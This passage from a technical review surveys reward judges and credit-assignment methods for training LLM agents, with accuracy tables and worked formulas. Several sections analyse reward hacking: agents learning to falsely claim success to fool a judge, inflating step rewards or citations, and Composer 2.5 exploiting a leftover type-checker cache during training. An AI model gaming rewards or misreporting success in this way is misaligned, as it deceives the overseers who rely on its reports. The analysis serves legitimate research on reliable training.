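Here $c_i$ is 1 if the agent meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is the number of points assigned to that criterion. A now gets 0 and B gets 0.6. The rubrics behind Plan-RewardBench's labels similarly give the lowest score to an agent that invents a tool result, however good its planning was.

With gates, a single false alarm on a critical check reduces a trajectory's score to zero. If a judge wrongly reports a failure on 5% of critical checks, and these errors are independent, about 19% of flawless trajectories score zero under a rubric with four such checks.

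Rosset and colleagues built a judge for web agents, the Universal Verifier, and attribute roughly half of its improvement during development to better rubrics. Language models that write rubrics tend to add requirements the user never stated. They also write overlapping criteria, so one early mistake is penalized several times. If the same call writes the rubric and scores the trajectory against it, the criteria drift toward whatever the agent did. The Universal Verifier therefore writes its rubric before it reads the trajectory. Then it finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, and these override the agent's claims.

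The Universal Verifier gives a total rubric score for how well the agent worked and a separate yes-or-no verdict on whether the user got what they wanted. An agent that finds the right product but is blocked by a login wall can get full marks for its work and still fail on the outcome. The outcome verdict also covers side effects not included in any rubric, such as an unwanted warranty in the shopping cart.

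The table compares it with two earlier judges, all running on GPT-5.2, on 106 trajectories labeled by outside annotators.

| Judge | Failures it passed | Successes it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | 8% | 31% |

The researchers' main claim, that the share of failures wrongly judged as successes fell from at least 45% to near zero, is less informative. The judges being compared ran on different models, and the near-zero figure comes from the 140 trajectories used to develop the Universal Verifier.

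Even an 8% false positive rate is high when an agent seldom succeeds. If 100 of 1,000 attempts succeeded, the Universal Verifier would pass 69 successes and 72 failures, so more than half of its rewards would go to failures. WebVoyager's judge would pass 82 successes and 252 failures.

### Judges that inspect the result

If the trajectory lacks the decisive evidence, a judge can get it by opening the saved file or querying the database. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps on 516 trajectories from web research, file and database work, and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, they replayed the agent's actions to restore the end state, then let the judge use tools. They report F1, which is high only if a judge passes most successes and few failures.

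| Judge | Reads the record | Can also investigate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.5 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.8 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.1 | – |

With tools, GPT-5-mini overtook every model that only read the record, except Gemini 3 Pro. Tools raised its score by 31 points for presentations but only 2 for one kind of database. More reasoning didn't reliably help, since GPT-5-mini scored 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high effort. The scores are less impressive than they look, because a judge that passed everything would get an F1 of 67 if half the trajectories were successful.

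A judge with tools also has to decide what to check and when to stop. It can reject the presentation with missing notes as soon as it finds one slide without them. In *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 instead requested a comparison of every slide and never reached a verdict. Prompted judges ranging from a 4-billion-parameter model to GPT-5.4 gave the correct verdict 68% to 70% of the time, averaged over desktop, phone and web tasks.

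VeriCUA trains the judge to make these decisions, while a second, frozen model carries out the checks. The judge earns the highest reward for a correct verdict without inspection, and it is penalized more for a wrong verdict if it didn't inspect anything. Inspection can alter the end state, and running the agent again may not reproduce it, so the judge gets only one attempt at each end state. The training therefore compares rewards across different end states.

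The trained 4B judge reached 74.1% agreement, and its checks used about half as many tokens as GPT-5.4's. It tied with GPT-5.4 at 82% on desktop tasks, the only kind it was trained on. Its overall lead over GPT-5.4 came mostly from the phone tasks.

### Do better judges train better agents?

Wang, Lu and colleagues trained the same 4B agent with rewards from different judges. They report that VeriCUA's rewards raised the share of tasks solved in at least one of four attempts by 3.2 points. On tasks that involve several applications, which the agent had not trained on, the share rose by 5.4 points. These gains correspond to 9 tasks out of 280 and 4 out of 74, so the evidence is encouraging but thin.

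Judges that were more accurate on Plan-RewardBench also tended to be more useful when Wang, Hu and colleagues had them pick one of four attempts by a Qwen3-32B agent on a separate test of tool use.

| Judge | Accuracy on Plan-RewardBench | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.2 8B | 50.7 | 49.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 66.5 | 52.1 |
| RRM-32B | 66.5 | 52.4 |
| Qwen-Max | 68.9 | 54.2 |
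| Qwen-Plus | 70.0 | 55.1 |
| Best possible choice | – | 61.5 |

This match is closer than the one between benchmark rank and usefulness among image reward models, but it is based on only five judges, and the two best come from the same model family as the agent. Picking among four attempts also gives an agent no chance to learn a judge's weaknesses.

The evidence conflicts on how much a judge's errors matter in training. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which studies rubric judges, concludes that training is robust to erroneous rewards. It measures a judge's errors by comparing it with a stronger judge, which can also be wrong, and doesn't examine which errors harm training. *No Free Checker* (Yu et al., 2026), a survey of judges for robots, finds that agreement rates and gains in the trained policy diverge, most of all when the judge supplies the training reward. It also finds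 that researchers rarely report both numbers for the same judge.

Both conclusions can be right, depending on the kind of error. Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict on a random 20% of trajectories. Successes then earn 0.8 on average and failures 0.2, so training still favors success. A second judge is wrong only when a failed agent claims to have succeeded, which at first happens in 20% of trajectories. Both judges start with 80% agreement, but an agent can get full reward from the second by always claiming success. A developer would see this difference only by measuring agreement again on the trained agent's trajectories.

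## Dividing one final reward among many steps

Even a perfectly accurate final reward gives only one number for a long task. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, cites a software-engineering setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. *Credit assignment* means working out which steps in an attempt deserve the reward or the blame.

### The same score for every token

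GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the algorithm that most of this research starts from, gives every step the same credit. The policy makes several attempts at one task, and each attempt gets a score relative to the group, called its *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

$R_i$ is the attempt's reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four attempts earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the successful attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. Training then makes every token of the successful attempt more likely. If the model opened the wrong file and misread it before recovering, the tokens for those mistakes also get 1.73. Every token of a failed attempt gets −0.58, even if the attempt was flawless until its last command.

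These errors average out over enough attempts, because harmful steps turn up more often in failures, but this can take many attempts when a step has only a small effect. Suppose an agent succeeds 45% of the time when it makes a certain mistake and 50% of the time when it doesn't. It takes about 800 attempts with the mistake and 800 without it for that difference to reach twice its standard error. If the mistake cut success from 75% to 25%, six of each would be enough. Zhang describes one result of such noisy training, the "echo trap", in which agents settle into repeating the same safe actions.

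Rare success causes a separate problem. If each attempt succeeds 2% of the time, a group of 16 attempts contains no success 72% of the time ($0.98^{16}$). The policy learns nothing from such a group because all the rewards are identical. A group would need 114 attempts to have a 90% chance of at least one success. Methods that only divide up the final reward can't help when every attempt fails.

Blaming a failure on its last few steps doesn't work well. *Choosing Before Acting* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that make long series of tool calls. In failed attempts, the decisive mistake had usually come well before the end, since 95% of them could not be rescued by going back one step, and 76% could not by going back four.

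### Process reward models

A *process reward model* scores each step instead of the whole attempt. In the usual training for chains of reasoning, as Lambert describes it, each step ends in a marker such as a blank line and has a label of 1, 0 or −1. The loss includes only the predictions at those markers.

Early process reward models relied on people to label the steps, which is expensive. Math-Shepherd instead restarts the model several times after each step and checks how often it reaches the right answer. If six of eight continuations succeed after step 4 and only one of eight after step 5, the error is probably in step 5. At eight continuations per step, a 30-step solution requires 240. A later method, OmegaPRM, reduces this number with a divide-and-conquer search.

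Continuations are much harder to get for agents. Zhang notes that resetting a sandbox can take seconds to minutes, and feeding the earlier text back to the model doesn't restore a changed website or database. It is also less clear which steps are correct, because an agent that clicks the wrong link can press the back button, and one that wants to post a comment may have to leave the page to log in first.

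Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, therefore score two other quantities. *Promise*, written $Q_t$, is the expected final reward after the action at step $t$. *Progress* is the change in promise since the previous step, $Q_t - Q_{t-1}$. If the chance of success after four successive actions is 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.6, the last three made progress of +0.2, −0.3 and +0.4, so the third action was the setback. The reward model's predictions $M_t$ learn from labels $\hat Q_t$ by minimizing

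$$\tfrac12\big(M_t-\hat Q_t\big)^2+\beta\Big[(M_t-M_{t-1})-(\hat Q_t-\hat Q_{t-1})\Big]^2$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight of progress. Suppose the labels for two steps are 0.5 and 0.2, and the predictions are 0.4 and 0.3. Each prediction is off by only 0.1, but the predicted progress is −0.1 when it should be −0.3. The second term penalizes that larger error.

Progress measures an action's own contribution only if the environment is deterministic, which Xi and colleagues assume. If a search engine happens to return nothing, promise falls and a sensible query gets a low progress score.

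To avoid restarts, AgentPRM makes its labels from its own predictions at later steps, a technique called *temporal-difference learning*. Without discounting, the label is

$$\hat Q_t = M_{t-1}+\sum_{k\ge 0}\lambda^k\,\big(M_{t+k}-M_{t+k-1}\big)$$

with the actual result in place of the last prediction. Take an attempt that succeeds at step 4 after predictions of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6, and set $\lambda$ to 0.5. The label for step 2 is 0.4 − 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.4, or 0.55, so training raises the prediction for that step from 0.3 toward 0.55. One attempt supplies labels for all of its steps, but the labels inherit the model's own errors.

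Xi and colleagues tested AgentPRM mainly as a guide for search. At each step, the agent kept the eight most promising partial attempts and tried eight actions from each. On WebShop, where an agent must find and buy a product that fits a description, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agent scored 76.0 with AgentPRM, 54.5 with a model of promise alone and 57.0 with an outcome reward model. On BabyAI, where an agent follows simple instructions in a grid world, the scores were 89.8, 89.1 and 83.7, in the same order.

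The outcome reward model was at a disadvantage because it was trained on finished attempts but had to rank unfinished ones. Widening the search with a 0.5-billion-parameter agent lowered the WebShop score from 19.5 to 8.0. This kind of search also needs copies of the environment, so it can't be used for an agent that sends real emails.

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) introduced a different method, also called AgentPRM. Small models trained with it beat GPT-4o on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks.

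### Step rewards from outcome labels alone

It is possible to get step rewards without any step labels. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) starts from the reward that a DPO-trained model's probabilities define, and uses it to score a whole solution $y$:

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}=\sum_t \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}$$

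The reward model $\pi_\phi$ is a language model, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model. Training makes $\sigma(r(y))$ high for correct solutions and low for wrong ones. The logarithm turns $r(y)$ into a sum with one term per token, and each term is that token's *implicit process reward*.

If $\beta$ is 1 and $\pi_\phi$ gives the three steps of a solution 2, 0.5 and 4 times the probability that the reference gives them, the step rewards are 0.69, −0.69 and 1.39. Their sum is 1.39, which corresponds to a predicted 80% chance that the solution is correct. Ratios of 1, 1 and 4 would give the same total and prediction, but no penalty for the second step. A single outcome label doesn't distinguish between these splits, so the model has to learn the difference from similar steps in other solutions that ended differently.

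On MATH, a set of competition problems, the implicit rewards beat the researchers' baselines, and adding Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve results further. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes PRIME, which keeps updating an implicit reward model during reinforcement learning, using only the outcomes of the policy's latest attempts.

Rewards for single tokens may be too fine-grained for agents. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that such rewards add noise as attempts get longer. Their method, iStar, computes one log-ratio for each step, which consists of the agent's reasoning and its action. It trains the reward model with the DPO loss on pairs of successful and failed attempts, using the previous version of the policy as the reference. The policy then learns from the sum of two advantages,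 one for the whole attempt and one for the step. The method needs no extra attempts, but the developer has to train a second language model alongside the policy.

### Looking back from the result

Another family of methods waits until the result is known and then re-estimates the value of each step. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, introduce HCAPO, which is based on the ratio

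$$\rho_t=\frac{h(a_t\mid s_t,\text{success})}{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the ordinary probability of action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, and $h$ is its probability given that the attempt succeeded. By Bayes' rule, the ratio equals the chance of success after the action divided by the average chance of success from that situation. An action that raises the chance from 20% to 60% has a ratio of 3. The value of a step is $\rho_t$ times the final reward.

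HCAPO estimates $h$ by putting the successful result in the model's prompt and having the model rescore its earlier actions. Tan and colleagues consider the denominator too hard to compute for free-form text, so they replace it with the average of $h$ over all steps of the attempt.

This changes what the ratio measures. Suppose an agent opens a search page, an action with probability 0.95 whether or not the result is in the prompt. It then picks the right product, which has probability 0.2 without the result and 0.6 with it. The true ratios are 1 and 3. HCAPO instead divides the two values of $h$, 0.95 and 0.6, by their average and gets 1.23 and 0.77, so the routine step gets more credit than the decisive one. A plausible fix would be to score each action with and without the result in the prompt, as self-distillation does with a user's follow-up message.

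HCAPO adds a normalized version of the step value to the GRPO advantage. A failed attempt has a final reward of zero, so all its steps get the same value. In successful attempts, HCAPO drops any negative correction to avoid doing harm. A mistake in a successful attempt therefore keeps its full GRPO advantage of 1.73, and HCAPO can only increase the advantage of other steps.

### Mixing and rescaling credit within a group

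Attempts at the same task sometimes pass through the same situation. If two agents reach the same product page and one buys while the other goes back, their later rewards show which action worked better. GiGPO, an extension of GRPO, uses these shared situations to compute an advantage for each step, which it adds to the advantage of the whole attempt. But shared situations can be rare, particularly in open-ended conversation, and a comparison between only two or three steps is noisy.

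*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes GACA, which varies the mix from step to step. If $A^E$ is the attempt's advantage and $A^S_t$ the step's, the policy trains on

$$A_t=(1-\lambda_t)\,A^E+\lambda_t\,A^S_t,\qquad \lambda_t=\min(0.5+0.25\,c_t,\ 1)$$

The number $c_t$ measures how surprising the agent's response was. It is the average negative log-probability of the response's tokens, divided by the average for the attempt. Suppose the winner, whose advantage is 1.73, made a bad move with a step advantage of −0.5. If the response at that step was twice as surprising as average, $\lambda_t$ is 1 and training discourages the move even though the attempt succeeded. If it was half as surprising as average, $\lambda_t$ is 0.625 and the combined advantage is 0.34, so training still reinforces the move.

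The idea is that an uncertain policy is probably choosing between actions with different consequences. This approach misses confident mistakes, which may be common. In Li and colleagues' study, the model's preferred tool had a lower success rate than an alternative at 49% of the decision points examined.

GACA adds very little computation because it uses probabilities already available from the attempts. Its calculations took 0.09 seconds in a training iteration of about 372 seconds.

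Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Credit*, a study from Meta, have the policy itself name the important steps. Agents on long tasks often have to replace their history with a summary when it gets too long. With Self-Credit, the summary also cites the earlier turns that supplied critical evidence. Training then multiplies the advantage of each cited turn by a weight that depends on who else cited a similar turn:

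- If at least two successful attempts cited it and no failed one did, the turn gets the largest boost.
- If both successful and failed attempts cited it, it gets no boost.
- If at least two failed attempts cited it and no successful one did, it gets an extra penalty.
- Other cited turns get a standard boost in successful attempts and no change in failed ones.

Without the comparison, a policy could get the boost by citing every turn. However, the weights are never below 1, so a mistake in a winning attempt still has a positive advantage, as with HCAPO.

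Finding similar turns also requires a rule for what counts as similar. For search agents, two searches can count as similar if they retrieve largely the same documents. Deciding when two edits to a program are the same step is harder.

### A hint at the faulty step

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a more direct approach for coding agents. If an agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets the error "Tool not found", and then makes hundreds of valid calls, the error barely affects the final reward. Cursor inserts a short hint just before the faulty turn, such as a reminder listing the available tools. It then applies self-distillation to that turn only, using the hint in place of a user's follow-up. This makes the model less likely to call the nonexistent tool and more likely to call a valid one.

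This can correct a mistake in a successful attempt, and it also works when every attempt in a group fails, since the hint doesn't depend on the result. Finding the faulty turn and writing a good hint is hard. It seems manageable for an invalid tool call or a breach of style, but much harder for a poor design decision that causes trouble 50 turns later. Cursor used the method for behavior ranging from coding style to communication. It doesn't explain how it finds the turns, and it doesn't report a comparison with a model trained without hints.

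### How step rewards get hacked

Each additional reward is another that could be wrong. Reinforcement learning usually values a step by the sum of the rewards that follow, so a policy can make up for a fatal error by adding steps that score well. Suppose one solution has step scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, where the 0.1 marks an error that ruins the answer, and a correct two-step solution scores 0.8 and 0.8. The wrong solution has the higher sum, 2.8 to 1.6. PURE, a method that both Zhang and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describe, uses the lowest score instead of the sum, which ranks the correct solution higher, 0.8 to 0.1.

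In *Self-Credit*, Yin and colleagues saw a related failure when they removed the penalty for turns cited only in failed attempts. Their 8-billion-parameter agent searched too much and didn't learn to commit to an answer, probably because it was trying to get the boost for cited turns.

The risk that step rewards will outweigh the final reward is clearest when the policy grades itself. In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose Self-Guide, in which the agent writes a short assessment of its progress before each action. A positive assessment earns 0.1, a neutral one 0 and a negative one −0.1, on top of a reward of 1 for success. When the self-assessment rewards have full weight, an agent that fails after 20 positive assessments gets 2.0, while one that succeeds in five steps gets at most 1.5.

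Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these rewards could bias the final policy. They leave the rewards out for the first 40 training steps, phase them in by step 50, and phase them out again between steps 70 and 80, so training ends on the true reward.

*Potential-based shaping*, which Ng and colleagues analyzed in 1999, avoids this bias by design. The developer assigns each situation $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, such as an estimate of the chance of success, and rewards a step from $s$ to $s'$ with

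$$F=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the task's discount factor. With $\gamma$ at 1, an agent that goes from a potential of 0.4 to 0.7 and back gets +0.3 and −0.3, so it earns nothing by going in circles. Over a whole attempt, everything cancels except the potentials at the start and the end. If the developer sets the potential to zero at the end of every attempt, the total is $-\Phi(s_{\text{start}})$. That is the same for every attempt at the task, so the best policy remains the best. (With a smaller $\gamma$, the discounted total works out the same way.)

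Such rewards have no effect in ordinary GRPO, because they add the same constant to every attempt in the group and subtracting the mean removes it. They help only if the algorithm credits each step separately, and then the developer has to preserve the cancellation. Normalizing step rewards within a group, as iStar does, would break it.

Over an attempt, AgentPRM's progress scores add up to the final promise minus the initial promise. If the final promise is only the model's estimate, an agent can raise the total by making a failed attempt look promising. Replacing that estimate with the actual result prevents this, because the total is then the true reward minus the initial promise, which is fixed before the agent acts.

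Even a correct outcome reward can reinforce cheating. During training on synthetic tasks, Composer 2.5 had to rebuild features deleted from a program. In one case it found a leftover type-checker cache and worked out a deleted function's signature from it. Better credit assignment would have made this worse, because it would have singled out the cache search as the step that led to success.

### Gains over GRPO

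The reported gains over GRPO are large for most of these methods. The table gives success rates for the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, alongside each study's GRPO baseline.

| Method | WebShop, GRPO | WebShop, new method | ALFWorld, GRPO | ALFWorld, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iStar | 80.1 | 86.5 | – | – |
| HCAPO | 66.1 | 73.8 | 77.6 | 91.4 |
| GACA | 66.1 | 83.6 | 77.6 | 98.2 |
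| Self-Guide | 65.6 | 80.5 | 83.6 | 95.3 |

GRPO's reported results on WebShop range from 65.6% to 80.1%, a difference larger than most of the reported gains. HCAPO scores 12.7 points lower than iStar on WebShop, but its baseline was also 14 points lower. Zhang concludes that methods can't be validly ranked across papers because the data, budgets and task versions differ.

Some of the gains aren't like-for-like, even within a study. The GACA paper takes its GRPO figures from the GiGPO paper. HCAPO's GRPO figures are identical to the decimal, so Tan and colleagues probably reused them too. The iStar result uses RLOO, a close relative of GRPO that scored 77.4% without iStar, so the like-for-like gain is 9.1 points. GiGPO reached 84.1% in the same study, and its error margin across three training runs overlaps with iStar's.

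GACA's tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model are the most informative, because they change only the division of credit.

| Credit on ALFWorld, 1.5B model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Whole attempt only | 85.9 |
| Steps only | 84.6 |
| Best fixed mix | 93.1 |
| GACA's weights, randomly reassigned to steps | 88.5 |
| GACA | 96.9 |

GACA scores 24 points above the published GRPO result of 72.8%, but only 11 of those points can fairly be attributed to better credit. In the developers' own setup, credit for the whole attempt alone, which is essentially GRPO, reached 85.9%, so more than half of the 24 points came from something else, perhaps longer training. A fixed mix already provides 7 of the 11 points. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the differences may be luck.

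Self-Guide's results need similar care, because writing an assessment helps an agent choose its next action even if the assessment earns no reward. On WebShop, writing assessments without rewarding them raised the 7B model's success rate from 65.6% to 76.6%, and the step rewards added another 3.9 points. On ALFWorld, the step rewards added 3.1 points for the 7B model and 8.5 for a 1.7B model.

WebShop and ALFWorld are short tasks, limited to 15 and 50 steps in GACA's tests. Yin and colleagues chose the harder BrowseComp-Plus, which requires an agent to combine facts from many documents, and GAIA, which consists of research questions that call for web browsing and other tools. They tested Qwen3 models on BrowseComp-Plus and a small Gemma 4 model on GAIA, and averaged the scores over three runs.

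| Training | BrowseComp-Plus, 32B | BrowseComp-Plus, 8B | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8 | 3.6 | 23.4 |
| GRPO | 33.3 | 27.7 | 34.3 |
| GiGPO | 38.2 | 26.1 | 13.3 |
| SUPO (summaries, equal credit) | 36.9 | 32.1 | 27.2 |
| Self-Credit | 47.0 | 40.6 | 39.2 |

SUPO is the fairest comparison on BrowseComp-Plus, because it also summarizes the history but gives every turn the same credit. Self-Credit beat it by 10.1 points with the larger model and 8.5 with the smaller. But the test has 83 questions, so a score of 47% has a standard error of about 5.5 points from the choice of questions alone. GiGPO did well on WebShop but fell below GRPO with the 8B model and below even the untrained model on GAIA, so success on the short benchmarks is evidently a poor predictor of success on harder tasks.

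### Would more attempts do just as well?

GRPO's errors average out over many attempts, so a developer could simply run more of them. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* offers some support for this, reporting that 20 times more reinforcement learning on the same pretrained model kept improving its coding, especially on difficult tasks. Cursor doesn't say how it divided the reward among steps.

A developer can also choose tasks of suitable difficulty. If the success rate per attempt rises from 2% to 20%, the share of 16-attempt groups without a success falls from 72% to 3%. Cursor already adjusts difficulty by selecting and creating harder tasks as its model improves.

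Whether finer-grained credit is worth the extra compute depends on the method. Labeling one 30-step solution takes 240 continuations, which use about as much compute as 120 complete attempts because the average continuation covers half the solution. Using that compute for extra attempts may well be better. GACA adds only a fraction of a second, enough time for practically no extra attempts, so there is little reason not to try it.

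Zhang found no systematic study of how to split a fixed budget between more attempts and finer credit assignment, and conjectures that finer credit helps more as tasks get longer, which seems likely. Plain outcome rewards are probably enough for short tasks with a reliable check and a reasonable success rate. For long tasks, the published results favor finer credit, but none comes from a comparison in which GRPO had the same total compute and ran until it stopped improving. Cursor added hints to Composer 2.5 because attempts had grown to hundreds of thousands of tokens and the final reward had become a noisy signal of what went wrong.

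Credit assignment matters most in long tasks, where there is the least evidence. Zhang finds that most tests run for 5 to 30 turns, while software agents routinely take 50 to 100 or more. Self-Credit's agents averaged 38 to 39 turns on BrowseComp-Plus, only somewhat more than in most tests. As the number of turns grows, estimating the credit for each turn takes more compute and becomes less reliable.

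Zhang also calls credit assignment under a learned, uncertain reward "largely unsolved". Liu and colleagues did test iStar on simulated social conversations, where success has no automatic check, and report that agents achieved up to 48% more of their goals, but GPT-4o judged the results. Chen and colleagues warn that the step signals used in training and evaluation may share mistaken assumptions about progress, in which case scores would rise along with the error.

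Finer credit assignment can even amplify a judge's mistakes. The judge in the earlier example passes any failed attempt that ends with a claim of success. GRPO would give that claim the same advantage as every other step. With AgentPRM, promise would jump from near 0 to near 1 at the claim, so the claim would get almost all of the progress and the agent would learn to make false claims much faster.
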